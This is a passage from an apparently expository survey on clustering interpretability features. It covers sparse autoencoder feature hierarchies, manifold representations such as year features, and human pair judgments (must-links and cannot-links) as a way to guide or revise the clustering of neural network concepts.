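The sixth kind produced no hierarchy, and most of the others had only two levels. The trends were similar for DINOv2 and Gemma 4. In the SAE with a built-in hierarchy, each lower feature had exactly one parent by design, but the lower features rarely represented a coherent concept.

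When the hierarchy could form freely, lower features had between 1.5 and 3.2 parents on average, which is strong evidence against the assumption that each item belongs to only one group. But some of those parents may be near-duplicates. In the deepest hierarchy, about 1,700 features fired on mostly the same pictures as another feature with the same parent.

Grandien and colleagues also found that a parent often didn't respond, or responded more weakly, when its child responded strongly, which researchers call absorption. This could lead a clustering algorithm to separate "tennis" from "tennis racket" because the two don't fire together as they should. A must-link could rejoin them.

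Other groups in the hierarchy would puzzle a human judge. One parent feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Most people would mark swimming and billiards as a cannot-link pair, but CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures and apparently groups them by the shared word. The study's quality scores came from image embeddings rather than human judgments, so they don't show how many of the hierarchies a person would accept. In a human-made hierarchy, though, the child scored as more specific than its parent on the same measure for 94% of the links.

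### Concepts without clear boundaries

Years, temperatures and colours vary continuously, and a network can represent them along a curve or surface, called a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues, whose test of similarity measures used nine features, also studied how SAEs represent manifolds in general. An SAE could use a small, fixed set of features that together span the whole curve, give each stretch of the curve its own feature, or spread the curve over many features that partly overlap.

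SAEs trained on artificial data with 48 known shapes, such as circles and spirals, captured the shapes best with about four features active at a time. Having fewer active features split the shapes into pieces, while having more introduced redundant features. A second experiment used five kinds of SAE, trained on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B over 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance mostly spread each manifold over many overlapping features. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when there were already many more features than dimensions it occupied.

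Some year features responded to the last digit, firing again every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The activation for 1987 therefore shares some features with the activation for 1977 and others with the one for 1985. A judge could use must-links to collect all the year features in one group, but couldn't express how they relate to each other. Judging the years themselves has the same problem as Ben-David's line of points, because if the judge puts each year with the next, they all end up in one group. If the judge separates the decades instead, the clustering has boundaries that the curve may not have.

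Bhalla and colleagues also searched for manifolds without human guidance, using the Ising coupling. They recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one they hadn't looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Human judges might not have thought to group the features of that manifold together.

### What pair judgments can express

A must-link is symmetric, so it can show that "tennis" and "racket" belong together but not that one is more general. It also can't express degree. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), earlier research found that language models' representations match people's category boundaries fairly well, but only weakly reflect how typical each member is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). Same-or-different answers would therefore miss some differences between models and people.

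For nested concepts, the researcher can tie each judgment to a level. If Dallas and Houston belong together at the state level, they also belong together at the country level. If Dallas and Atlanta belong in different groups at the state level, they also do at the city level. One answer can therefore settle several levels, and the judge can say "same" at one level and "different" at another without contradiction. This works only if the groups form a tree, so it can't handle a billiards feature that belongs under both "pool" and "games".

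Overlapping clusters allow that. Let $z_i$ be a list with a 1 for each group that item $i$ belongs to and a 0 for every other group. A must-link then requires at least one shared group, and a cannot-link requires none:

$$z_i\cdot z_j\ge 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad z_i\cdot z_j=0$$

When groups can overlap, a feature for the Texas Rangers can share one group with "Texas" and another with "baseball", even if "Texas" and "baseball" share none. Must-links are then no longer transitive, so one wrong answer can't merge two large groups. But each answer also settles only one pair, so methods that ask fewer questions by inferring some answers no longer work.

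Letting items join more than one group also gives the algorithm too much freedom. With 30 groups, an item that can join one or two has 465 possible placements instead of 30. The algorithm could even satisfy every must-link by creating a separate group for each pair, so the objective has to penalize extra memberships. How large that penalty should be for activations is an open question.

### The missing direct test

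As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that clusters a network's activations or features using people's answers to pair questions about them. Dalvi and colleagues collected answers of this kind but didn't feed them back into the clustering. Zhao and colleagues let people steer the search for a concept, but with labelled image patches rather than pair answers. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used odd-one-out choices to train a linear map that brought image networks closer to human judgments, including on held-out images, but the map wasn't meant to improve a clustering.

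In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) went further in revising a network's own clusters. Their network learns from unlabelled pictures of simple objects and encodes properties such as colour and shape separately. A clustering algorithm then groups the encodings of each property, and each cluster serves as a concept. Sometimes two clusters both represent purple. A user can merge them, which has the same effect as adding must-links between all their members. A user can also delete a cluster that makes no sense.

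A test of the revisions used Sudoku puzzles with pictures in place of digits, such as a yellow sphere for every 1. A program could solve a puzzle only if the clusters led it to identify every picture correctly. With ten example pictures per digit, the program solved about half the puzzles using the unrevised clusters. Simulated human feedback substantially increased the number solved, especially when there were few examples. GPT-4's feedback also helped with few examples, but it made the results worse with more, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed or merged too much.

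No real people gave feedback in that experiment. The revisions also came after the clustering, so merging the two purple clusters did not help the algorithm place an object that neither cluster contained.
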